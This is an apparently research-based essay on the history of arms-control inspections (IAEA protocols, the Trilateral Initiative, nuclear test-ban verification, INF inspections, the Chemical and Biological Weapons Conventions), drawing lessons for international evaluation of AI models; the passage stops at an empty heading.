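Iraq's secret programme led the IAEA to ask for more than accounts of declared material. In 1997 its board approved a model additional protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. States that sign one declare more of their nuclear activities, including research and the manufacture of specialised equipment. They also grant complementary access, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice to check that the declaration is complete. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States had pushed hard for the protocol because it would make secret programmes easier to find.

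All five nuclear-weapon states have signed protocols, but these differ much more than the underlying agreements do. The American protocol follows the model almost word for word and includes complementary access. Britain and France allow limited complementary access, while China and Russia supply information but allow none. China brought its protocol into force in March 2002, about seven years before the United States did, but it gives inspectors no new access.

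The American protocol has one large addition, the national security exclusion. The State Department's article-by-article analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, explains that the United States may refuse to apply the protocol where this would give the IAEA access to activities with direct national security significance, or to places or information connected with them. Because the exclusion covers connected information, it is wide, and inspectors could lose access to a building because it contains a secret they have no interest in.

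The Chinese and American protocols protect secrets in opposite ways. Under China's, inspectors can visit only the sites on its list and cannot request access elsewhere, though China sends them documents. The United States lets inspectors in by default but reserves the right to refuse. The American approach gives an inspectorate more, at least as long as Washington refuses sparingly, because each refusal is visible and somebody may have to explain it.

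In its findings in the U.S. Code, Congress called the protocol "completely voluntary" for a nuclear-weapon state and stressed the benefit of persuading countries without the bomb to sign their own. Johnson had reasoned the same way thirty years earlier. In both cases the United States wanted other countries inspected, by itself or by the IAEA, and accepted milder inspections at home to make the request look fair.

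The United States has much less reason to set an example in AI than it had with nuclear safeguards, because most countries have no frontier models for it to worry about. It would most like to inspect China's models, and China would want actual access to American models in return.

### The Trilateral Initiative

Ordinary safeguards never covered the weapons themselves. But after the Cold War, the United States and Russia were dismantling thousands of warheads and had far more plutonium than they needed. Each had an interest in showing that this material would not go back into bombs. In September 1996 the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, and the head of the IAEA, Hans Blix, set up the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could check this.

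Secrecy was the main difficulty. Inspectors normally measure the exact amount and composition of the plutonium in a container, but the mass, shape and composition of warhead parts are weapon design secrets. The IAEA had its own reason to be careful, since it exists partly to stop such knowledge from spreading. One solution was to melt the parts down and mix the material until it no longer revealed those secrets. That would have taken years, and inspectors would have had to trust the owner about what went into the furnace. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA office responsible for the work, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that what verification achieves depends partly on when it begins.

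The three parties instead designed a system for inspecting the material while it was still secret. It relied on an information barrier, which works roughly as follows:

1. The owner puts a sealed container into a shielded measuring device.
2. One detector records gamma rays, whose energies show whether plutonium is present and whether its composition is typical of weapons. Another counts neutrons that arrive close together, from which a computer can estimate the mass.
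3. The computer compares the results with thresholds that both sides agreed in advance.
4. The inspector sees only a yes or a no for each question, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. The measurements themselves never leave the device.

This solves the owner's problem, but the inspector has to trust a green light without seeing the data behind it. The owner also needs to know that nobody has hidden a recorder or transmitter in the equipment. Each side therefore wants to examine the device thoroughly, and neither wants the other to be alone with it. The experts partly solved this by calibrating and testing the device with plutonium that wasn't secret, so that inspectors could see it give the right answer for a known sample before they relied on it for an unknown one. A similar barrier might one day let an evaluator test an AI model without seeing its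 weights.

The Initiative would also have been a bigger commitment for both governments than the voluntary offers. According to Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, material was to enter the system irreversibly and stay under IAEA monitoring indefinitely, so neither country could have withdrawn it by giving notice.

By 2000 the parties had made good progress on arrangements for a first facility in each country, and that year's NPT conference called on them to finish and carry out the plan, but they never did. According to Shea, elections brought new leaders to power in both countries (Vladimir Putin in 2000 and George W. Bush in 2001), and the incoming governments decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". The Initiative closed in 2002.

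Shea's account is plausible, although he had run the project and had reason to blame politicians rather than the equipment. The equipment was not ready either, and scientists kept working on the plutonium device after the Initiative ended, demonstrating a prototype only in 2009. Still, a delay of a few years would not by itself have stopped governments that wanted the result. Verification would have restricted both governments permanently, and no one was offering them anything further in return. They had not signed the draft verification agreement, so they could leave without breaking a promise. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the draft could still serve as the basis for an agreement between the IAEA and any nuclear-weapon state.

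## How the United States and the Soviet Union came to inspect each other

The United States and the Soviet Union had to let each other in to inspect their weapons, since neither relied on the IAEA for that. In 1963 they gave up on a complete ban on nuclear tests, partly because they couldn't agree on how many inspections a year to allow on Soviet territory. In 1988 an American team was stationed at a Soviet missile factory and a Soviet team in Utah. Instruments had improved by then, but the bigger change was in what Moscow thought it would lose by letting Americans inspect.

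### The Geneva experts

The test-ban talks began because of fallout. Tests in the open air spread radioactive debris, which frightened the public and let anyone who collected a sample downwind detect the test. In September 1957 the United States showed that testing underground could avoid both problems. The explosion, called Rainier, had the force of 1,700 tons of TNT, and none of its debris escaped. From a distance, the only sign of such a test is a small tremor, and about ten earthquakes a day produce tremors of similar size.

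The two governments disagreed about what should come first, much as they had over the Baruch Plan. At first Moscow wanted to ban tests and then set up controls, while Washington wanted the controls first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out whether anyone could police a ban. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, but then agreed. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, make a point similar to Khrushchev's about the American scientists who advised Eisenhower. Experts can estimate how many explosions a network of instruments will miss, but whether that number is acceptable is a political question.

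The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958 and agreed on a plan for 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships. This network would identify 90% of underground events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts did not settle who would decide on these visits. The Western governments wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet government wanted a commission to consider each case, with a veto for every member.

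The plan rested on data from one underground explosion. After more tests in Nevada that autumn, the Americans announced that the network would work only down to about 20 kilotons. The two sides sent scientists back to Geneva in late 1959 to examine the new data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how they divided along national lines over almost everything, including which seismograph was better. Their central disagreement was over how strong a tremor (M, its magnitude) an explosion of a given force (Y, in kilotons) would cause:

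American formula: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet formula: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the teams roughly agreed about large explosions. For one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. The gap matters because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets eventually estimated 3,000. The Soviets had left out the smaller explosions and readings from stations at distances where signals are unusually weak. An American mathematician accused them of distorting the numbers.

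The Americans also presented a theory that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity would produce a tremor up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion could be mistaken for a one-kiloton one. The Soviet scientists first refused to discuss this, then suggested that a cavity might make the tremor stronger, and finally admitted that the theory was sound but doubted that anyone could use it in practice.

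The American estimates were much too pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, the US Air Force's seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s the figure was about zero, according to Richards and Zavales. All the scientists had very little data, and even Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, defended the cavity theory in Geneva, so politics alone doesn't explain the error.

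### Three inspections or seven

In 1960 the United States proposed visiting the sites of only a sample of suspicious tremors, since nobody could visit them all. The two governments then argued for three years about the sample's size.

| | Washington asked for | Moscow would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| November 1961 | Up to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
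| April 1963 | About 4 (30 over seven years), according to press reports | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawing the offer |

The April figure comes from Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, and the figure of seven comes from a chronology in Time. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that President Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five.

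A few random inspections can deter cheating, because a country developing a new weapon would probably need several tests. Suppose that seismologists cannot explain 15 tremors in a year. If one of them is a secret test, three random inspections would have a 20% chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 47% chance. If five are secret tests, three inspections would have a 74% chance of reaching at least one, and seven would have a 98% chance. These figures assume that inspectors who go to the right place find proof, which is optimistic.

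Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, told the Soviets that Washington wanted about one inspection for every five unexplained events. By the summer of 1962, better data had cut the estimated number of unexplained events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year. Dean's rule would then give two or three inspections a year, which is what Khrushchev later offered. The Americans could still argue for more, because their latest draft also banned tests too small to reach that magnitude. In a letter reproduced in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean 1963), Dean also argued on practical grounds that a country with only two or three inspections would always hold some back in case something worse happened later in the year.

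A misunderstanding made the quarrel worse. Khrushchev believed that Washington would settle for three inspections because his deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, had reported that Dean said so in the autumn of 1962. Dean denied this, writing that he had spoken of a "small" number and had said eight to ten when Kuznetsov pressed him. According to Arms Control Today's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Khrushchev felt betrayed when Kennedy then asked for eight to ten. The American delegation later said publicly that it regretted any misunderstanding.

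Three and seven seem close enough for a compromise, so the number of inspections was probably not the main obstacle. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and he also feared what honest ones would find. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote in July 1962 that Khrushchev wanted above all to hide his "relative weakness", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev confirmed this in his memoirs. His suspicion of American motives had some basis, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales doubt that enough senators would have supported a complete ban even if Moscow had accepted his number.

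In July 1963 the two sides gave up on banning underground tests and agreed with Britain to ban all others. They had little trouble agreeing to this treaty, which provides for no inspections, because each could watch for violations from outside with its own aircraft, sensors and satellites, which arms controllers call national technical means. The treaty ended fallout from American and Soviet tests but did little to slow the arms race. The American military supported it only on condition that underground testing continued, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. China, which was about to test its first bomb, saw the treaty as directed against it and refused to sign.

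### A limit that nobody could check

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Ifft, one of the negotiators, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that they finished in five weeks. Each side promised to give the other data on the rock at its test sites and the force of some past explosions, which would make seismic readings more accurate. But they were to exchange the data only after both had ratified the treaty, which they did not do until 1990, so from 1976 they observed the limit without the data they needed to check it.

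Americans soon accused the Soviets of cheating. The trouble was partly geological, because the hard rock at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits tremors better than the softer rock in Nevada. Two formulas that Richards and Zavales quote from later research show how much this matters:

Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The second formula gives a magnitude of about 6.1 for a legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk. For a tremor of that size, the Nevada formula gives a yield of about 470 kilotons. American seismologists corrected for the difference in rock, but British seismologists corrected for it more fully, and their lower estimates proved more accurate. Ifft writes that he still doesn't know whether the Soviets ever broke the limit.

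### Gorbachev opens the test site

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted a complete test ban. The United States usually answered that nobody could verify one, and offering inspections let him address that objection. He also had less to hide than Khrushchev, because Soviet nuclear forces were now about equal to American ones and American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile bases since the 1960s.

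Gorbachev took several steps toward accepting inspection in 1986. In September, 35 states, including both superpowers, agreed in Stockholm to give advance notice of large military exercises in Europe and to let one another inspect them. A host could not refuse an inspection, but it did not have to accept more than three a year, the same number Khrushchev had offered. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. This was a fairly easy place for Moscow to begin, because inspectors can learn much less from troops in a field than from a laboratory.

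Private scientists had reached the nuclear test site before that. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near Semipalatinsk and three near the Nevada site, with joint American and Soviet staff. The first was in place on 9 July (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). A Soviet scientist told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that Moscow had approved the project to convince sceptics that instruments inside the country could verify a ban. The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, so the stations at first recorded earthquakes and background noise. They still made it harder to claim that Moscow would never allow foreign instruments near its test site. Amramina and Pilipenko argue that such groups can achieve what politicians cannot. But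 only the American government could sign a treaty, and it remained unconvinced by seismic methods.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Ronald Reagan did not want a complete ban, but he offered to negotiate further limits on testing once the two sides had agreed on how to verify the 1974 treaty. They disagreed on the method. Washington wanted a system called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole 10 or 15 yards from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows how strong the explosion was. Moscow preferred to measure tremors from many miles away, which is less accurate but does not require foreigners to work near a bomb.

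The two governments decided to try both methods on real explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The hosts also measured each explosion so the teams could compare results. The Nevada test cost $25 million and was held solely to try out the methods. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, the Americans also brought home rock samples from Semipalatinsk, the first Soviet geological data they had seen. The samples were directly relevant to the old argument about cheating.

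Both sides were satisfied, and new verification rules for the 1974 treaty took effect in December 1990. Each country had to announce all its tests in advance. The other side could send inspectors for explosions above 35 kilotons and use the cable for those above 50 kilotons. It could also record certain tests at three seismic stations in the host country. The host could fit a device to the cables to stop them picking up signals about the bomb's design.

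Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada and later helped set up the Trilateral Initiative, thought the main result was that the two countries' weapons scientists had met, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a precedent for rivals working together on AI. But its success was narrow. The cable can measure a test that the host has announced but cannot find a secret one, so the experiment did little to settle whether anyone could verify a complete ban. The rules also came late. The Soviets monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992, and the Americans never monitored a Soviet test under the treaty because Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in 1991.

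### Inspecting missiles

The most extensive inspections came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them.

Early in 1987, the final year of talks, the Americans asked for the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere and at any time. They had often demanded more inspection than Moscow would accept, so they hadn't had to accept such inspections themselves. That year, however, Soviet negotiators began to agree, and wanted the same rights in the United States and allied countries. Washington dropped the demand in August, partly because American intelligence agencies and defence companies didn't want Soviet officials entering any plant they chose. Such broad inspection rights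 had also become less necessary. The two sides had just agreed to ban these missiles everywhere, so a satellite sighting of even one after the deadline for destroying them would prove a violation.

The final treaty therefore allowed inspections only at listed sites. Both countries carried out many inspections, according to Federation of American Scientists figures up to June 1994.

| Kind of inspection | Purpose | American | Soviet or Russian |
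|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the first declarations | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watch the host destroy missiles | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | Confirm that a site has stopped missile work | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Return to listed sites | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring | Watch the gates of one factory | 290 | 279 |

The treaty gave both sides the same rights, but the Americans made more visits because the Soviet Union had more missiles and bases. In the first 60 days, American teams inspected 129 sites and Soviet teams inspected 21. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. By June 1994, each side had used all 105 of the short-notice inspections allowed up to then.

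Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors at one factory in the other. The Americans chose Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that it allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so it was hard to tell by satellite which one was leaving in a closed container. Inspectors at the gate could measure containers and look inside some of them, but they could not move freely around the factory. The Soviets chose a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile. They had less need for inspectors there than the Americans had at Votkinsk, but equal treatment mattered politically.

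Something like gate monitoring might suit AI data centres, although checking what hardware enters and leaves would reveal little about how it was used.

*Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that only two countries had signed the treaty, but many of their missiles were in other countries, whose governments also had to consent to inspections. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States recognised twelve of its successor states as parties to the treaty. Four of them, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine, divided the inspections of American sites among themselves, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012).

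### How the inspections ended

The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the ban on the missiles was permanent. The United States later accused Russia of developing a new missile that violated the ban, which Russia denied. Inspectors might have missed such a missile even if inspections had continued, because they could visit only the sites on the old lists. The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and the treaty ended that August.

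New START, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which the host kept covered to hide their design. The two countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

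The visits stopped for political reasons, since the equipment and procedures had worked for a decade. Either government could end the visits on its own, and once one side stopped admitting inspectors, the other had little reason to keep admitting them.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The complete nuclear test ban that Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on became a multilateral treaty in 1996. The United States and China both signed it on the first day, but neither has ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Countries that have not ratified it often point out that a rival hasn't either, according to Wikipedia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries, including the United States and China, have ratified it.

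The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates. More than 300 stations around the world detect tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. They send their data to an organisation in Vienna, which shares it with members. China and the United States both host stations, so both have multilateral monitoring on their own territory without a binding treaty. This is probably a more encouraging precedent for an AI body than the US-Soviet inspections are. But a seismic station mostly reveals what happens underground, whereas an AI evaluator would examine a commercial product that may also have military uses.

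No inspections can take place until the treaty is in force. Any member will then be able to request one, and the host will not be able to veto it, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council must approve. That threshold was a compromise between many Western governments, which wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council voted to stop them, and China, which wanted a high threshold for approval because it feared that the United States would use its intelligence agencies to justify inspections of Chinese sites. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining. A country suspected of cheating could lobby them, but would have little time because the council must decide within four days of the request.

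## Chemical inspections accepted, biological inspections refused

An AI evaluation body would mostly deal with companies that have trade secrets to protect. Trade secrets were a minor issue at missile bases and nuclear test sites. The closest precedent is probably the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States and China have both let a multilateral inspectorate into hundreds of commercial factories. The treaty took effect in April 1997, bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons, and has 193 members. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it gives the United States and China the same duties as every other member.

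### Which plants get a visit

Every year, companies tell their government how much of certain chemicals they made or used, and the government passes the figures to the OPCW. These declarations determine which sites inspectors routinely visit. The Convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules, ordered roughly by commercial use. It also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making ingredients for weapons.

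The thresholds and time limits below come from the *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, a guide for American companies from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The site counts come from the OPCW (2025).

| Group | Typical contents | Yearly amount that opens a site to inspection | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Longest routine visit |
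|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons such as sarin | 100 grams | 28 | 11 | Agreed for each site |
| Schedule 2 | Direct ingredients of weapons, made in small commercial quantities | 10 kg to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and ingredients made in bulk, such as phosgene | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Anything from solvents to plastics | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 | 24 hours |

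In the last two groups, the OPCW picks sites at random, giving less weight to those it has already visited. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit a plant in the last group about once in 32 years. If a government hid weapons work in one such plant, inspectors would have roughly a 27% chance of visiting it within ten years, and they might still miss the work. Inspectors took and analysed samples in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024.

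The problems that OPCW inspectors find are mostly in the paperwork. In 2024 they recorded no uncertainties about compliance, but in 108 inspections they recommended adding information to the declaration. Trade records are worse. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 large shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that members had declared. An AI body that relied on declarations of compute or models should also expect many errors, most of them probably innocent.

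### Inside the factory

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a government receives the name, nationality and qualifications of every proposed inspector and has 30 days to reject any of them without giving a reason. Anyone it does not reject is accepted. It can object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the host cannot remove anyone from that team. A government can therefore keep out a suspected spy but cannot delay an announced inspection by disputing who is on the team. If rejections leave too few inspectors, the OPCW's director-general can take the matter to its Executive Council.

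These rules allow a country to reject every inspector of one nationality, provided enough others remain. The U.S. Code's *Annual report on inspections* requires the president to tell Congress each year how many inspectors the United States has barred. The United States and China would probably each want the same right to reject the other's nationals at an AI evaluation body.

A routine visit to an American plant begins with a company briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors then tour the site, follow the production lines, and compare the company's records with its declaration. They choose what to examine and can question employees with a government representative present. The host's staff take photographs and samples at the inspectors' request, and the host may keep part of every sample. Before leaving, the inspectors show their preliminary findings to the host, which can correct mistakes.

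The company can hide a good deal during an inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggests covering sensitive equipment, logging off computers, blacking out irrelevant parts of documents, planning routes around secret processes, and admitting only some of the inspectors to certain rooms. American officials accompany the team and decide whether a request for access is reasonable. Arms controllers call this managed access. It works best when the inspectors have a narrow question. A team that wants to know whether a plant makes a nerve agent can test a sample only for listed chemicals, without learning the recipe for the company's product, much as with the information barrier in the Trilateral Initiative.

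The inspectors' report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the OPCW keeps it confidential. The treaty's confidentiality annex has the same legal force as its main articles, according to an article-by-article analysis by the U.S. government. The OPCW's latest annual report still refers to one former owner of chemical weapons, widely understood to be South Korea, only as "a State Party", because that country asked it to.

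After about a hundred inspections of American plants, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) reported no loss of confidential business information. This doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because a company might not notice that a visitor had learned something useful. But companies with a serious complaint would have had strong reason to take it to Congress.

### How often inspectors have come

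China has received more industry inspections than any other country. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 475 by April 2023 in the *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Its State Council Information Office put the total at 508 by the end of 2024 in a white paper carried by China Daily, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). China had about 28% of the world's inspectable chemical sites in 2023, and might have received even more inspections if the treaty didn't limit how often inspectors can visit the two largest groups of plants in any one country. For the United States, that limit is 20 visits a year, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

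American companies had hosted 67 inspections by February 2006 and 100 by late 2008, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That is about one a month. At that pace, the total would have reached just under 300 by the end of 2024, though the actual total is probably lower because of the pandemic. Inspectors also spent years watching the United States destroy its chemical weapons stockpile, which it finished doing in July 2023.

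Congress did not pass the law allowing industry inspections in the United States until October 1998, and the first took place in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted, inspectors had made more than 300 visits to industrial sites in other countries, including some sites owned by American companies. Other countries had in effect gone first, though the United States had already made a binding promise to accept inspections too.

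China cooperates with routine inspections and pays over 20% of the OPCW's budget, but it resists anything more ambitious. Its ministry wants inspections to be better balanced geographically and to place no additional burden on industry. China voted against the OPCW's budget five years in a row from 2018 because part of the money paid for a team that identifies who used chemical weapons in Syria. It argues that the treaty doesn't give the organisation this role. China may react similarly if an AI evaluation body assigns blame as well as reporting test results.

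### Why both countries joined

By the 1990s neither government thought it needed chemical weapons. Gas is awkward to store and harms troops with masks and protective suits much less than it harms civilians. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would destroy its whole stockpile and give up even retaliatory use once the treaty was in force. The inspections would therefore protect a ban that Washington already wanted, and American soldiers would be safer if other countries disarmed too.

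China had its own reason to accept chemical inspections, because the inspectorate that visits its factories also puts pressure on Japan. Japanese forces left large numbers of chemical weapons buried in China in 1945, and the treaty obliges Japan to destroy them. By the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 of these items and Japan had destroyed 118,620 of them, with OPCW inspectors checking the work. Of the 621 inspections China had hosted by April 2023, 146 concerned Japanese weapons.

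Chemical companies could have blocked the treaty in the United States, but most of them supported it. They did not want to be associated with poison gas, and they had helped shape the inspections. Industry representatives advised the negotiators throughout the 1980s, and governments held trial inspections at working plants to learn what inspectors would need to see and what a company could safely keep out of view. By the time the Senate considered the treaty, managers knew fairly well what an inspection would involve.

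Staying out would also have cost them business. Members may not export Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the American rules proposed in 1999, explain that trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members had to stop after 28 April 2000, while exports of Schedule 3 chemicals required a certificate about their final use. The main American industry association warned that companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed outside. Competitors elsewhere could have taken over their customers. The leading AI companies face less competition of this kind, so other countries could not easily put the same pressure on them.

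The US Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect. China's legislature had approved ratification in 1996, but China apparently waited to see what the United States would do, and both countries formally joined on 25 April 1997. Because they joined on the same day, neither government risked opening its factories to inspectors while the other stayed out.

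### The exceptions in American law

The 1998 law that put the treaty into effect also weakened it. Under the U.S. Code's *National security exception*, the president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he decides that the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty contains no such right. The American additional protocol for nuclear inspections has a similar exception, and a president could presumably use a clause like these to stop an AI body from evaluating any model with military uses.

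The law also forbids sending samples from American plants to laboratories abroad. The treaty lets inspectors send samples to outside laboratories when they think it necessary, and at least two laboratories must then analyse each one. Suitable laboratories in the United States could still do the analysis, but other countries would have to trust results produced in the country under inspection. Arms control specialists warned at the time that other countries might copy both exceptions.

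Ordinary companies have much less power to refuse, because officials seek a warrant if a plant denies consent. A comparable law for AI would prevent one reluctant company from keeping the United States out of an agreement its government had made. It would also protect cooperative companies from losing out to rivals that refused testing.

### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine visits go only to declared sites. For suspected secret sites, the treaty provides for challenge inspections. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse, as Wasil and colleagues point out. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs votes in favour to go ahead.

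The host still has protection. It can wait up to 108 hours after the team lands in the country before letting inspectors inside the perimeter, although they may watch vehicles leaving while they wait. Once they are inside, it can use managed access, which includes covering equipment and limiting sample analysis to listed chemicals. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question another way.

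No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one has to make a public accusation and back it with evidence, which may expose its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the government embarrasses itself and makes the accused country look innocent. The United States suffered a similar embarrassment in 1993, when it alleged that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and a search in a Saudi port found none. The episode helps explain why China distrusts inspections that begin with American intelligence.

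No member has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, so the first request would look like an exceptionally serious charge, which makes members more reluctant to make one. They have preferred milder methods. In Syria, where the government used chemical weapons after joining the treaty, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions and a team to question its declarations. But Syria kept out the investigators assigned to identify who was responsible, so they had to work without visiting the sites. The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can know how much.

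For AI, this suggests letting the evaluation body test on its own schedule or select tests at random. If testing required one country to accuse another, it might never happen.

### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Members share information voluntarily. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union secretly developed them despite the treaty, until defectors exposed the programme.

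In January 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text. Countries would declare their biodefence programmes, which develop protection against biological attack, along with their most secure laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would visit some of these sites at random, make further visits to clear up questions about a declaration, and investigate suspected violations at a member's request. The text clearly followed the chemical treaty, though its routine visits were somewhat less intrusive.

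On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would fix it. He gave three main reasons:

- Declarations and visits would expose biodefence work. An enemy could learn which diseases the United States had prepared for, and so which ones it had not.
- Drug and biotechnology companies could lose trade secrets. The companies themselves had lobbied hard against random visits.
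- A cheater would probably escape anyway, because it could work in a small undeclared laboratory or clean up a declared one before inspectors arrived.

The same inspections could be both too intrusive and too weak, because honest companies show inspectors their real work while cheaters hide theirs. More thorough visits would have intruded further on honest companies without necessarily catching many more cheaters.

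European governments and other supporters of the protocol replied that it would be worthwhile even if it missed some violations, because it would make cheating riskier and more expensive and give governments a lawful way to follow up suspicions. Hosts would control what visitors saw, as they already did at chemical plants, and the negotiators had already softened the visits, partly to satisfy Washington. The existing treaty had no inspectors, so it detected even less than the protocol would.

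The supporters were right that managed access addresses much of the complaint about trade secrets. It is less effective for biodefence, where even the subject of the research can be secret. That September, *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. Officials called the work defensive. The work showed why the US government feared visits and why other countries would want to make them.

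Other governments were also obstacles. China supported a protocol in principle but was wary of routine visits, and it joined Iran, Pakistan and others in objecting to the export controls that Western countries coordinated among themselves. In May 2001 several of these governments wanted to keep negotiating from an older draft in which the main disputes were still open. Russia wanted agreed lists and quantities of dangerous organisms. The talks required consensus, so Tóth's text could well have failed even with American support. Because the United States rejected it first, the others never had to show how much inspection they would accept. China has since called for new negotiations on a binding protocol, but it risks little by doing so while the United States refuses.

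### What an inspector can recognise

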